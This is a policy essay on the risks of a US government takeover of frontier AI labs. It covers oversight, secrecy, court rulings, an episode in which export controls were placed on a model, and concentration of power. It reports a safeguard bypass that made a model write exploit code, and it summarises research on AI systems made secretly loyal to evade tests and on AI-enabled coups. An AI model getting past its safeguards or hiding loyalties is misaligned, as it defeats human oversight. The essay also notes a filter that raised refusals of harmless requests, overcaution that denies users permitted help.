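The risk team would estimate the probability of disaster at each stage, separately from the people deciding what to do about it. The Challenger disaster shows why this separation matters. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. An independent team would remove one source of wishful thinking, but it might still be badly wrong because nobody has an established method for calculating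 such odds for AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers can't yet write a convincing safety case for models far beyond current ones, so following her rules strictly would delay AGI. A government that took over a lab to raise money for the unemployed would have the most reason to weaken those rules. It could appoint more compliant board members or ask Congress to lower the voting threshold. But if the government wanted to slow job losses, it would welcome the delays and might keep them in place after the safety problem was solved.

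Most of these measures don't require a takeover. Congress could require private labs to let staff halt training, to protect employees who report dangers, and to submit safety cases to an independent board. It could also set one danger threshold for every American lab, which would end much of the race between them.

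## Who oversees a lab that the government controls

An independent safety board can check a private lab because the company doesn't choose the board's members. If the government ran the lab, one president could appoint both the lab's managers and the officials who inspect them. That president would also command the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which would be the lab's most demanding customers.

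Suppose a government-owned lab finds that its new model can break into hospital computers. The regulator wants to delay the release, the Treasury wants the revenue to pay for unemployment relief, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wants to use the model against foreign networks. A private lab could take its regulator to court, and the public would learn about the dispute. With a government-owned lab, the president would settle the dispute, probably in private, and outsiders might never know that the regulator had lost. This could happen even if everyone acted in good faith, because a government that owns, uses and regulates a company loses money or military capability when it enforces the rules.

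### How secrecy and immunity weaken outside checks

Outsiders can still find out what a government lab is doing and object to it, but secrecy and the government's legal immunity make this harder.

| Check | Effect of secrecy | Effect of government status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Inspectors need clearances and may see only part of the work | The Justice Department holds that one federal agency can't sue another |
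| Courts | Officials can withhold evidence as a state secret | People can sue only where Congress has allowed it |
| Legislators | A few members get briefings they can't discuss | Congress still controls the money |
| Auditors | They may be unable to publish what they find | The president can dismiss inspectors general, but not Congress's own auditor |
| Press | Officials can refuse requests for classified records | Agencies must answer information requests, but companies need not |
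| Whistleblowers | Talking to a journalist may be a crime | The main whistleblower law doesn't cover intelligence agencies |

The rule on state secrets comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over a military plane crash, and the Supreme Court, without reading the accident report, let the air force withhold it. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. Judges who don't read the evidence can't tell whether officials are using the rule to hide their own mistakes.

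A takeover could in principle make a lab more open, because the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and not to companies, but much depends on the takeover's legal form. In 2011 a federal appeals court refused a request for records of political donations by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although a federal agency was running both companies as conservator. The court held that the records weren't the agency's because nobody there had read them or relied on them. A lab in conservatorship might likewise be able to keep its records from the public, even though the government controlled it.

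### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once gave a single agency nearly all these roles. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb programme. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and told the commission both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. One congressional committee, which strongly supported nuclear power, supervised the commission.

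The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers concluded that too little was known to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and kept the advice from the public. After an outcry, Congress required the advisers to publish their reports. The reactor partly melted in 1966, though very little radiation escaped.

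The commission was equally reluctant to publish bad news about accidents. A study it released in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Scientists updating the study in 1965 put the figure at about 45,000. The commission released their work only in 1973, when critics were demanding it under the Freedom of Information Act.

People who lived downwind of the commission's bomb tests in Nevada had little success in court. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent in ten of the first 24 cases, largely because officials hadn't properly warned people or measured their exposure. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law doesn't allow suits over officials' policy choices, and the court decided that the safety plans for the tests were such choices. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990.

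The most damaging evidence came from the commission's own research. If a reactor lost its cooling water, an emergency system was supposed to flood the core before it melted. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The commission issued interim rules and, starting in January 1972, held public hearings that lasted more than a year. Under questioning by environmental groups, experts from laboratories the commission funded said they doubted the rules were adequate. By then a federal court had ruled that the commission's handling of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of the law.

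Congress abolished the commission in October 1974. Its licensing work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its weapons and research work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Safety scandals were part of the reason. President Nixon also wanted faster licensing during the oil crisis, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), the NRC's official history.

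The split gave private reactors a regulator with no duty to promote them, but the NRC inherited its predecessor's staff and many of its habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

The government's own weapons plants gained much less, because the NRC had no authority over most of them. The Energy Department continued to own the plants and judge their safety. The uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, polluted the surrounding air and water for decades. When Ohio sought fines, the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the federal government was immune from penalties for past violations of two environmental laws. Congress removed the immunity for hazardous waste later that year. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had to raid the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado in 1989 to expose environmental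 crimes, for which the contractor paid $18.5 million.

A government-run lab would resemble Fernald, a government-owned uranium plant, more than a private reactor. Giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies helps only if the regulator has authority over government-owned facilities.

### Public power plants and water utilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, found a pattern similar to Fernald's at thousands of ordinary facilities. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Some belonged to public bodies, mostly local governments, and others to private owners. Konisky and Teodoro used regressions to compare the two groups while accounting for other differences, such as size.

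| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking Clean Air Act rules | 9 percent more likely |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violations | 20 percent more likely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14 percent more |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29 percent more likely |
| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | 20 percent less likely |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking-water violation | 3 percent less likely |

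Konisky and Teodoro argue that complying with regulations is often harder for a public owner than for a private one, because elected officials have to raise taxes or prices to pay for new equipment. A public owner can also ask other politicians for relief. Fines deter it less, because taxpayers or customers pay them and no shareholder loses money.

These differences can cancel out in a count of fines. Suppose 10 of every 100 private plants commit a serious violation and regulators fine half of the violators, for a total of five fines. If 12 of every 100 public plants commit one and regulators fine 40 percent of the violators, the total is also about five. Someone who counted only fines would think the two groups behaved equally well.

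The study can't prove that ownership caused the gap, because public and private facilities may differ in ways the data don't record. Some of the differences in punishment are also small. But in most of these cases a state or federal regulator was dealing with a different government, usually a city. A federal regulator and a federal lab would share a boss, so the regulator could well be even more lenient.

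### The order against Fable 5

The conflict can arise even when the government doesn't own the lab. In June 2026 the government was already using Anthropic's models and testing them before release, and for 18 days it restricted who could have them.

Documents and public statements establish the main events. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed the licence requirement for foreign users, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company withdrew both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

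Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a rule about military-intelligence users and on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The department had apparently never used the law this way.

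Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that power. The order also covered foreigners from every country, although the rule on military intelligence names particular countries.

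#### The evidence

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

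Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also write the code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government has not published evidence that would let anyone judge its side.

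#### Who asked for the order

Accounts of what happened before the letter come mainly from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. An Anthropic source said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers and also sells its own AI models, so officials had good reason to check its warning independently.

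People close to Anthropic said the government knew about the release in advance and either approved it or didn't object. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed a real problem and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

#### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, after what he described as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Lutnick made lifting the controls conditional on the company's promises to detect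 security risks and cooperate, according to a letter cited by DW.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal, so the department can use the same theory again. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Cairo Review expects the episode to produce a more formal review process, because labs, cloud companies and several agencies improvised the process this time.

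The government can be justified in acting quickly when a model may be helping hackers, and a hearing beforehand would sometimes take too long. Anthropic could still publicize the order within hours and dispute the evidence, but the managers of a government-owned lab would need permission to do either.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The public learned much less about the government's next reported intervention. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they also restricted access to the research.

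It is disputed whether the government asked them to stop. On 3 December The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked both labs to pause this research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that neither the agency nor the labs had confirmed or denied the report by the next day. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause, but wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

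VandeHei also claimed, more broadly, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He didn't name the models or explain what legal power officials had used. If his account is right, companies have been obeying decisions that no outsider could challenge.

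There were sensible reasons for caution. Publishing the methods could have helped criminals, and Chinese theft of the research would have been serious. VandeHei himself thought the government had handled the matter well.

But the NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes. A weakness in widely used cryptography makes the first job harder and the second easier. In this case the agency publicly urged a faster move to safer standards, so it doesn't seem to have kept the weakness for its own use. If the NSA controlled the lab that found the next weakness and did keep it for its own use, no independent company would know enough to object.

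Public protest has helped undo this kind of secrecy before. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. He and his university protested in public, and officials withdrew the order within months.

### Whether an independent commission could resist a president

One answer to these conflicts is to give oversight to commissioners whom the president can't easily fire. For most of the past century, Congress could do this by letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

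In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. The ruling rests on the idea that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must be removable at will.

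The Court didn't fully define executive power. Its examples include issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI regulator that licensed models or punished labs would do most of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its members without cause.

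Senator Sanders proposed a commission that would vote the public's shares in AI companies. Courts would probably treat its power as executive too, because it would use public property to make private companies pursue goals set by Congress. This is a slightly harder case, though, because the commission's supporters could argue that a shareholder doesn't execute the law.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court left in office a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference to the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. An AI commission would have no such history. The three dissenting justices objected that the majority never explained why only monetary policy deserved this protection.

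A president who fires commissioners can still face political consequences. In 1973 Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general before he found an official willing to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and the public reaction forced him to accept a new prosecutor. People reacted because the dismissals were public and they understood what the prosecutor was investigating. Firing a commissioner after a classified disagreement about a model would attract less attention.

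#### Voting rules in place of job security

Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring minimum attendance and supermajority votes. For example, if a seven-member commission can have at most four members from one party and needs five votes to act, the president's party needs at least one vote from outside it. The president could fire the three members from outside the party, but the remaining four couldn't act.

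Whether the five-vote rule restrains the president depends on what happens when the commission can't reach five votes. A deadlock blocks him if a lab needs those votes before it may release a model or give the military a new use of one, but it lets him do as he likes if the commission needs them to stop the lab. The Federal Election Commission, for example, needs four members to make most decisions. It fell below that number in spring 2025, after Trump had removed one commissioner and others had left, and could no longer vote on enforcement cases.

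Requiring approval would protect the public better, but it could delay an urgent security fix. Congress could exempt changes that only tighten a model's safeguards.

### End dates, separate regulators and published orders

A fixed end date would help against orders like the one on Fable 5, which had no expiry. Emergency court orders issued without hearing the other side normally lapse after 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under the same rule, Lutnick would have had to show a judge his evidence by 26 June or let the order end. But an end date would do little if a president could renew the order alone. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. An extension should therefore need a vote in Congress or a court's approval.

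Separate regulators are still useful after *Slaughter*, although the president can fire them. An agency whose only job is safety hires different people, keeps its own records and has to put its disagreements in writing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have a federal centre test the most capable models before release, but the centre could only recommend changes. Developers would publish the findings and their response, and could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. This arrangement is convenient for OpenAI, and the oversight would be even weaker for a government-owned lab, because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department and its director would report to a cabinet member whom the president can fire.

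Congress could make oversight more independent by using its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The office's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the *Slaughter* decision left open whether its rule covers agencies of the legislative branch. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so the auditor could inspect a lab and report on it but not order it to stop. Congress could also waive the lab's immunity, as it did for hazardous waste after Fernald, so that states and injured citizens could sue.

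Requiring officials to publish their orders would probably improve oversight the most for the least money. The public knew about the Fable 5 order within hours, so lawyers could question its legal basis, a customer could sue and security experts could dispute the evidence. According to VandeHei, talks about the cryptography research had been going on since the summer by the time anyone outside could assess them. A law could require officials to publish every order to a lab within a few days, with its legal basis and a summary, and send the secret details to a court and to congressional committees. Officials would have to delay publication if it would reveal an unrepaired weakness, but they could still disclose that they had issued an order.

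Officials could avoid a law requiring publication of their orders to a lab by making informal requests instead. Congress could make unwritten requests unenforceable and forbid agencies to punish a lab for refusing them. That would protect a private lab with good lawyers. But managers appointed by the president would rarely refuse, so at a government-owned lab the duty to publish would have to cover instructions from the White House as well as formal orders.

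## How a takeover could concentrate power

Power is more concentrated when a leader needs fewer people's consent to act. Suppose a president wants an AI model to search every American's private messages for signs of disloyalty. If a private company owns the model, he may need the company to cooperate, engineers to adapt the model, a judge to approve the searches and Congress to pay for them. Any of the four could stop him. If the government owns the lab, he appoints its managers and AI does the engineers' work, only the judge and Congress could still stop him. A law that only required him to publish his orders to the lab would not give anyone the power to refuse them.

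Concentration of power differs from political capture because it depends on who could stop officials, rather than on what they use a lab for. A president whom nobody could stop might still act in the public interest, but people would be relying on his character and that of every later president.

### Private labs, state-directed labs and a single project

The table compares four ways of organizing a country's frontier labs.

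| Pattern | Who can refuse the head of a lab | Who can refuse the president | Where customers can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private labs | Staff, investors, regulators and courts | Each lab, unless a law compels it | Another lab |
| One private leader | Staff, regulators and courts | The lab, whose help he can't get elsewhere | Weaker models |
| Several state-directed labs | Staff and the officials who direct the lab | Labs that will risk their licences and contracts | Another lab under similar orders |
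| One state project | Staff and the president | Congress, courts and staff | Weaker or foreign models |

Competition among private labs restrains the labs more than it restrains a president. A lab that mistreats its customers loses them to a rival, but a president needs only one capable lab to cooperate. For example, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other leading labs reportedly accepted them.

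A single leading private AI lab could become a rival to the government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It also describes less dramatic outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow the leading project and competitors soon catch up.

China, where the state steers several labs, comes closest to the third pattern. The fourth would concentrate power most, because the same person would control the armed forces and the only frontier lab. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as high for a US national project and medium for lightly regulated private labs. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low for the national project and high for the private labs. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but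 they show the trade-off in locking up a dangerous model, which keeps it from terrorists but also from everyone who might have used it to resist the government.

Taking over one lab wouldn't create a single frontier AI project if its rivals survived. In *AI 2027*, the government comes much closer to a single project by shutting down the trailing ones for security reasons. A financial collapse could have the same effect without anyone planning it. If most labs went bankrupt and the government combined their computing power to save money, it could end up with the country's only frontier lab.

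### The debate over a single Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI efforts. Hadshar and Davidson describe the note as rough and think the effect of a merger is very unclear, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

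The best argument for merging the labs is that they would no longer have to rush to beat one another. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain may be modest. Teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when labs examine each other's models or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

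A takeover could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen it, leaving more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A large project could also become bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. And if officials had justified the takeover as a way to beat China, they would find a pause harder to defend, even with a comfortable lead.

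A merger would also have mixed effects on security. A single project would have fewer systems that could fail and better access to government protection, but it would be a more attractive target. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought expects a merger to work better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill and a strong motive to overcome good defences.

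Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, for three reasons:

- **Fewer expert critics:** no rival lab would have the knowledge and the motive to expose abuses.
- **Less access:** a project without competitors would have little reason to sell its best models cheaply, or at all.
- **Closer ties to the White House:** a president has limited time, so he could supervise one project much more closely than ten.

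A single state project could let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could also bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But the project would share its models only as long as its policy required it, because unlike a private lab, it wouldn't lose business by withholding them. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring such limits once it became very powerful.

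Two of their assumptions matter most. They thought regulation could probably control a race between American labs. That now looks less likely, because the main American safety agreement was still voluntary two years later. They also put the chance of disaster from AI that works against human interests below 10 percent. Someone who thought that danger much greater might accept more concentrated power in exchange for safety. But Barnett and Scher, who consider human extinction the likely default, rate the risk of losing control as high under both a national project and private labs, and want an international halt instead.

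Some people support a single AGI project because they think one is inevitable and would rather design it well. Hadshar and Davidson argue that it isn't inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. The government can also get military help from labs through contracts, as it does from weapons makers. They conclude that having a good version of either arrangement matters more than choosing between one project and several.

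### How a small group could seize a state

People who try to seize power illegally usually need many helpers, who can refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, legislators got into the National Assembly and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

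In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power in three ways. First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Second, whoever trains the systems could make them secretly loyal to one person, in a way that tests would not detect. Third, a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than any opponent could.

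A takeover would make it easier for a president to train AI systems to obey them personally and to restrict others' access to the most capable ones. The president already commands the army and would now also control how the lab trains its models and who may use them. The head of a private lab would first have to get systems loyal to himself into the armed forces, which might be possible if the forces bought all their AI from his lab. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to use several independent suppliers for critical systems, which a government that had merged the labs could no longer do.

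No government has armed forces that can operate without people, and nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. The full argument depends on AI being able to do nearly everything soldiers, officials and engineers do. But power could become more concentrated well before AI reaches that point. A president who needed 500 willing people instead of 50,000 would find them more easily and could keep the plans secret for longer.

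A jobs crisis could speed this up. With tax revenue from wages falling, replacing federal employees with AI would look like a sensible way to save money. Each replacement would also remove someone who could have refused an illegal order or told a journalist about it.

### A government that no longer needs workers

Citizens can lose influence without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state acting in their interests. They do it deliberately, mainly by voting and protesting, and they also have influence because the state needs them to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff its offices and obey the law without constant force. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need had pushed rulers to become more responsive. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted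 skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

If AI does the work, the second kind of influence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to weaken the first kind too. A government with automated surveillance could break up protests before they grew, and laws that AI had drafted and interpreted might become too complex for ordinary people to use.

A strike puts less financial pressure on a government that relies less on taxes on work. These taxes supply about two-thirds of US federal revenue, so if half the country's workers stopped earning, the government would lose about a third of its income. If work supplied only a tenth of its revenue, the same strike would cost it 5 percent, and by then many people would have no job to strike from.

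*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares governments funded by AI with those funded by oil. A government that depends on taxpayers gains when it builds schools and protects small businesses, because productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by oil or AI gets little financial return from either. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine think AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because it doesn't run out and could also replace the people who run the army and the civil service.

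The political influence of retired people is a good reason to doubt the bleakest version of this argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet Social Security is the largest programme in the federal budget, and politicians are afraid to cut it. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which has been enough to protect their benefits. However, they also have the support of workers who expect to grow old and want the same benefits. A country where most adults had no work would lack that support, so the example doesn't show that votes would protect people for long if nearly everyone lacked economic power.

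The comparison with oil also assumes that AI is very profitable for companies the government can tax or own. If competition passes most of the gains to the labs' customers, the government has no single large source of income to rely on. A takeover of all the labs could create one, because it would end the competition that keeps prices down.

### What oil wealth did to democracy

Political scientists have tested the claim about oil for decades and still disagree. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, tracked countries over time, some as far back as 1800, instead of comparing countries at one time. This avoids mistaking some older difference, such as a history of weak courts, for an effect of oil. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and some results pointed towards more democracy.

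In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then nationalized the companies or forced better terms on them. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil harms democracy by giving rulers money, the harm should appear only after that change.

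The data fit this prediction. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year, the gap was fivefold. They also criticized Haber and Menaldo for asking whether oil states had become more democratic over time, rather than whether they had done so more slowly than other states.

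The size of the effect is less certain. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person was associated with a fall of one point over five years if the change began in 1980, but 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because the records of when each country gained control are too poor.

*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) tested the link between government revenue and democracy more directly, with much better revenue data. It found that resource wealth harms democracy over the long term, mainly by changing where governments get their revenue. This supports Drago and Laine's main mechanism and suggests that a few years of AI income during a crisis would do less political damage than a permanent takeover.

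These findings are an uncomfortable precedent for nationalizing AI, because oil became a problem for democracy at about the time governments took the profits from private companies. But the findings mostly concern dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Andersen and Ross cite research in which oil had no effect, on average, on countries that were already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom *The Intelligence Curse* cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies avoided the harm.

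#### Norway and Oman

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. The OECD's *To benefit from plenty* attributes its success to good policies and institutions. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and it already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press.

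The United States also had elections and independent courts long before AI, which is a reason for optimism. But Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs. Its government has never had to share out oil money among people whose work it no longer needed.

A government can treat people generously without giving them power, as Oman's did. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers spend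 on welfare when they fear a revolt.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, therefore exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia as living in abject poverty. Mass unemployment might leave Americans with decent payments but very little say in government. If Eibl and Hertog are right, those payments would also become less secure once AI made revolt hopeless.

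### Whether private power is safer

Supporters of public control can reply that a few unelected executives already hold enormous power. Anthropic's founders, for example, can usually outvote its public shareholders. Americans can't vote out the head of a lab the way they can a president. If one company's AI did most of the country's work, its owners could bargain with the government almost as another state would.

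That reply is strong if the alternative to a takeover is a private monopoly, but much weaker if the alternative is several competing labs. A company has no police or army, and Congress can regulate it, tax it or break it up. A president who took over the labs would add their powers to those of the presidency. Which danger is greater depends on four facts.

| Fact | State control is safer if | Private control is safer if |
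|---|---|---|
| Elections | A president who loses hands over the lab | Officials could use the lab to win or avoid an election |
| Courts | Judges can see secret evidence and officials obey rulings | Secrecy and immunity keep cases out of court |
| Number of rivals | One company is far ahead of the rest | Several labs are about equally capable |
| Spread of access | A company keeps its best models for itself | Many people can use models close to the best |

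In late 2026 most of these facts favour keeping the labs private under stricter public rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, open models are only months behind, and Anthropic has been able to fight the Pentagon in court, though with mixed results. Public access is the most doubtful of these facts, because labs and the government use some models that the public can't. The balance would change if one lab automated its research, left its rivals years behind and stopped selling its best models. Even then, Congress could order the company to share those models, which would restrain its owners without giving their power to the president.

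### Safeguards against a government that wants to evade them

A safeguard that relies on the president's compliance is little use against a determined president. Safeguards work better when someone outside the president's control holds something the president needs.

#### Divided control

Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. Private companies would then adapt its models and sell them. A president could try to evade this limit by ordering the project to finish a model in secret for his own use. Outside inspectors might notice the extra computing, but only if they could measure it without his permission.

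Dividing the work between two federal agencies would help less, since the president can now fire the heads of both. Belfield favours a partnership with companies and allied countries, which might be harder to misuse because the president can't fire officials of other governments. But if all the data centres were in the United States, he could shut the partners out and keep using the models. The partners would need to hold something he couldn't replace, such as a share of the project's computing power, located on their own territory.

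Developers could also reduce the risk by training a model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and independent experts could test it for hidden loyalties. But a government that owned the lab could retrain the model after the test, so for as long as the government used the model, inspectors would need to keep checking that the version in use was the one they had approved.

#### Broad access

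A law could make the leading project sell access to models close to its best. Forethought also suggests making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. Rivals would be about a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, and six months behind if it grew a hundredfold. The models might differ just as much in either case.

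A president could evade this law by classifying the newest model or declaring it too dangerous to share. Sometimes he would be right, since a model that helps design biological weapons shouldn't be widely available. Congress could let him withhold a model's dangerous abilities but not the whole model, and let a court with access to classified evidence hear objections. Broad access would be harder to undo than the other safeguards, because a president can't easily take back weights that many companies already have.

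#### Legislative consent

Congress could require the government to get its approval before using frontier AI in policing or giving it command of weapons inside the country. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress would generally have to pass a new law to withdraw that approval, and the president could veto that law. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the approval instead expired every year, a majority in either chamber could end it by refusing to renew it.

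Congress's other main power is its control of spending, and AI income could weaken it. A very profitable government lab could fund itself instead of asking Congress for money. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, because a law authorized it. Congress could probably give a government lab similar freedom, so it should require the lab to send its earnings to the Treasury and request its budget each year.

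#### Dividends fixed by law

If the president could decide who received AI payments, he could reward his supporters and frighten everyone else. A fixed formula that pays every adult the same amount would prevent that. It would also give nearly every voter a reason to object if the money stopped.

Alaska's experience shows how easily a government can depart from a formula. State law sets out how to calculate the yearly payment from the oil fund, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it. The state's highest court ruled in 2017 that the payment needed the legislature's approval each year, regardless of the formula. Federal benefits aren't much safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that people have no property right to future Social Security payments.

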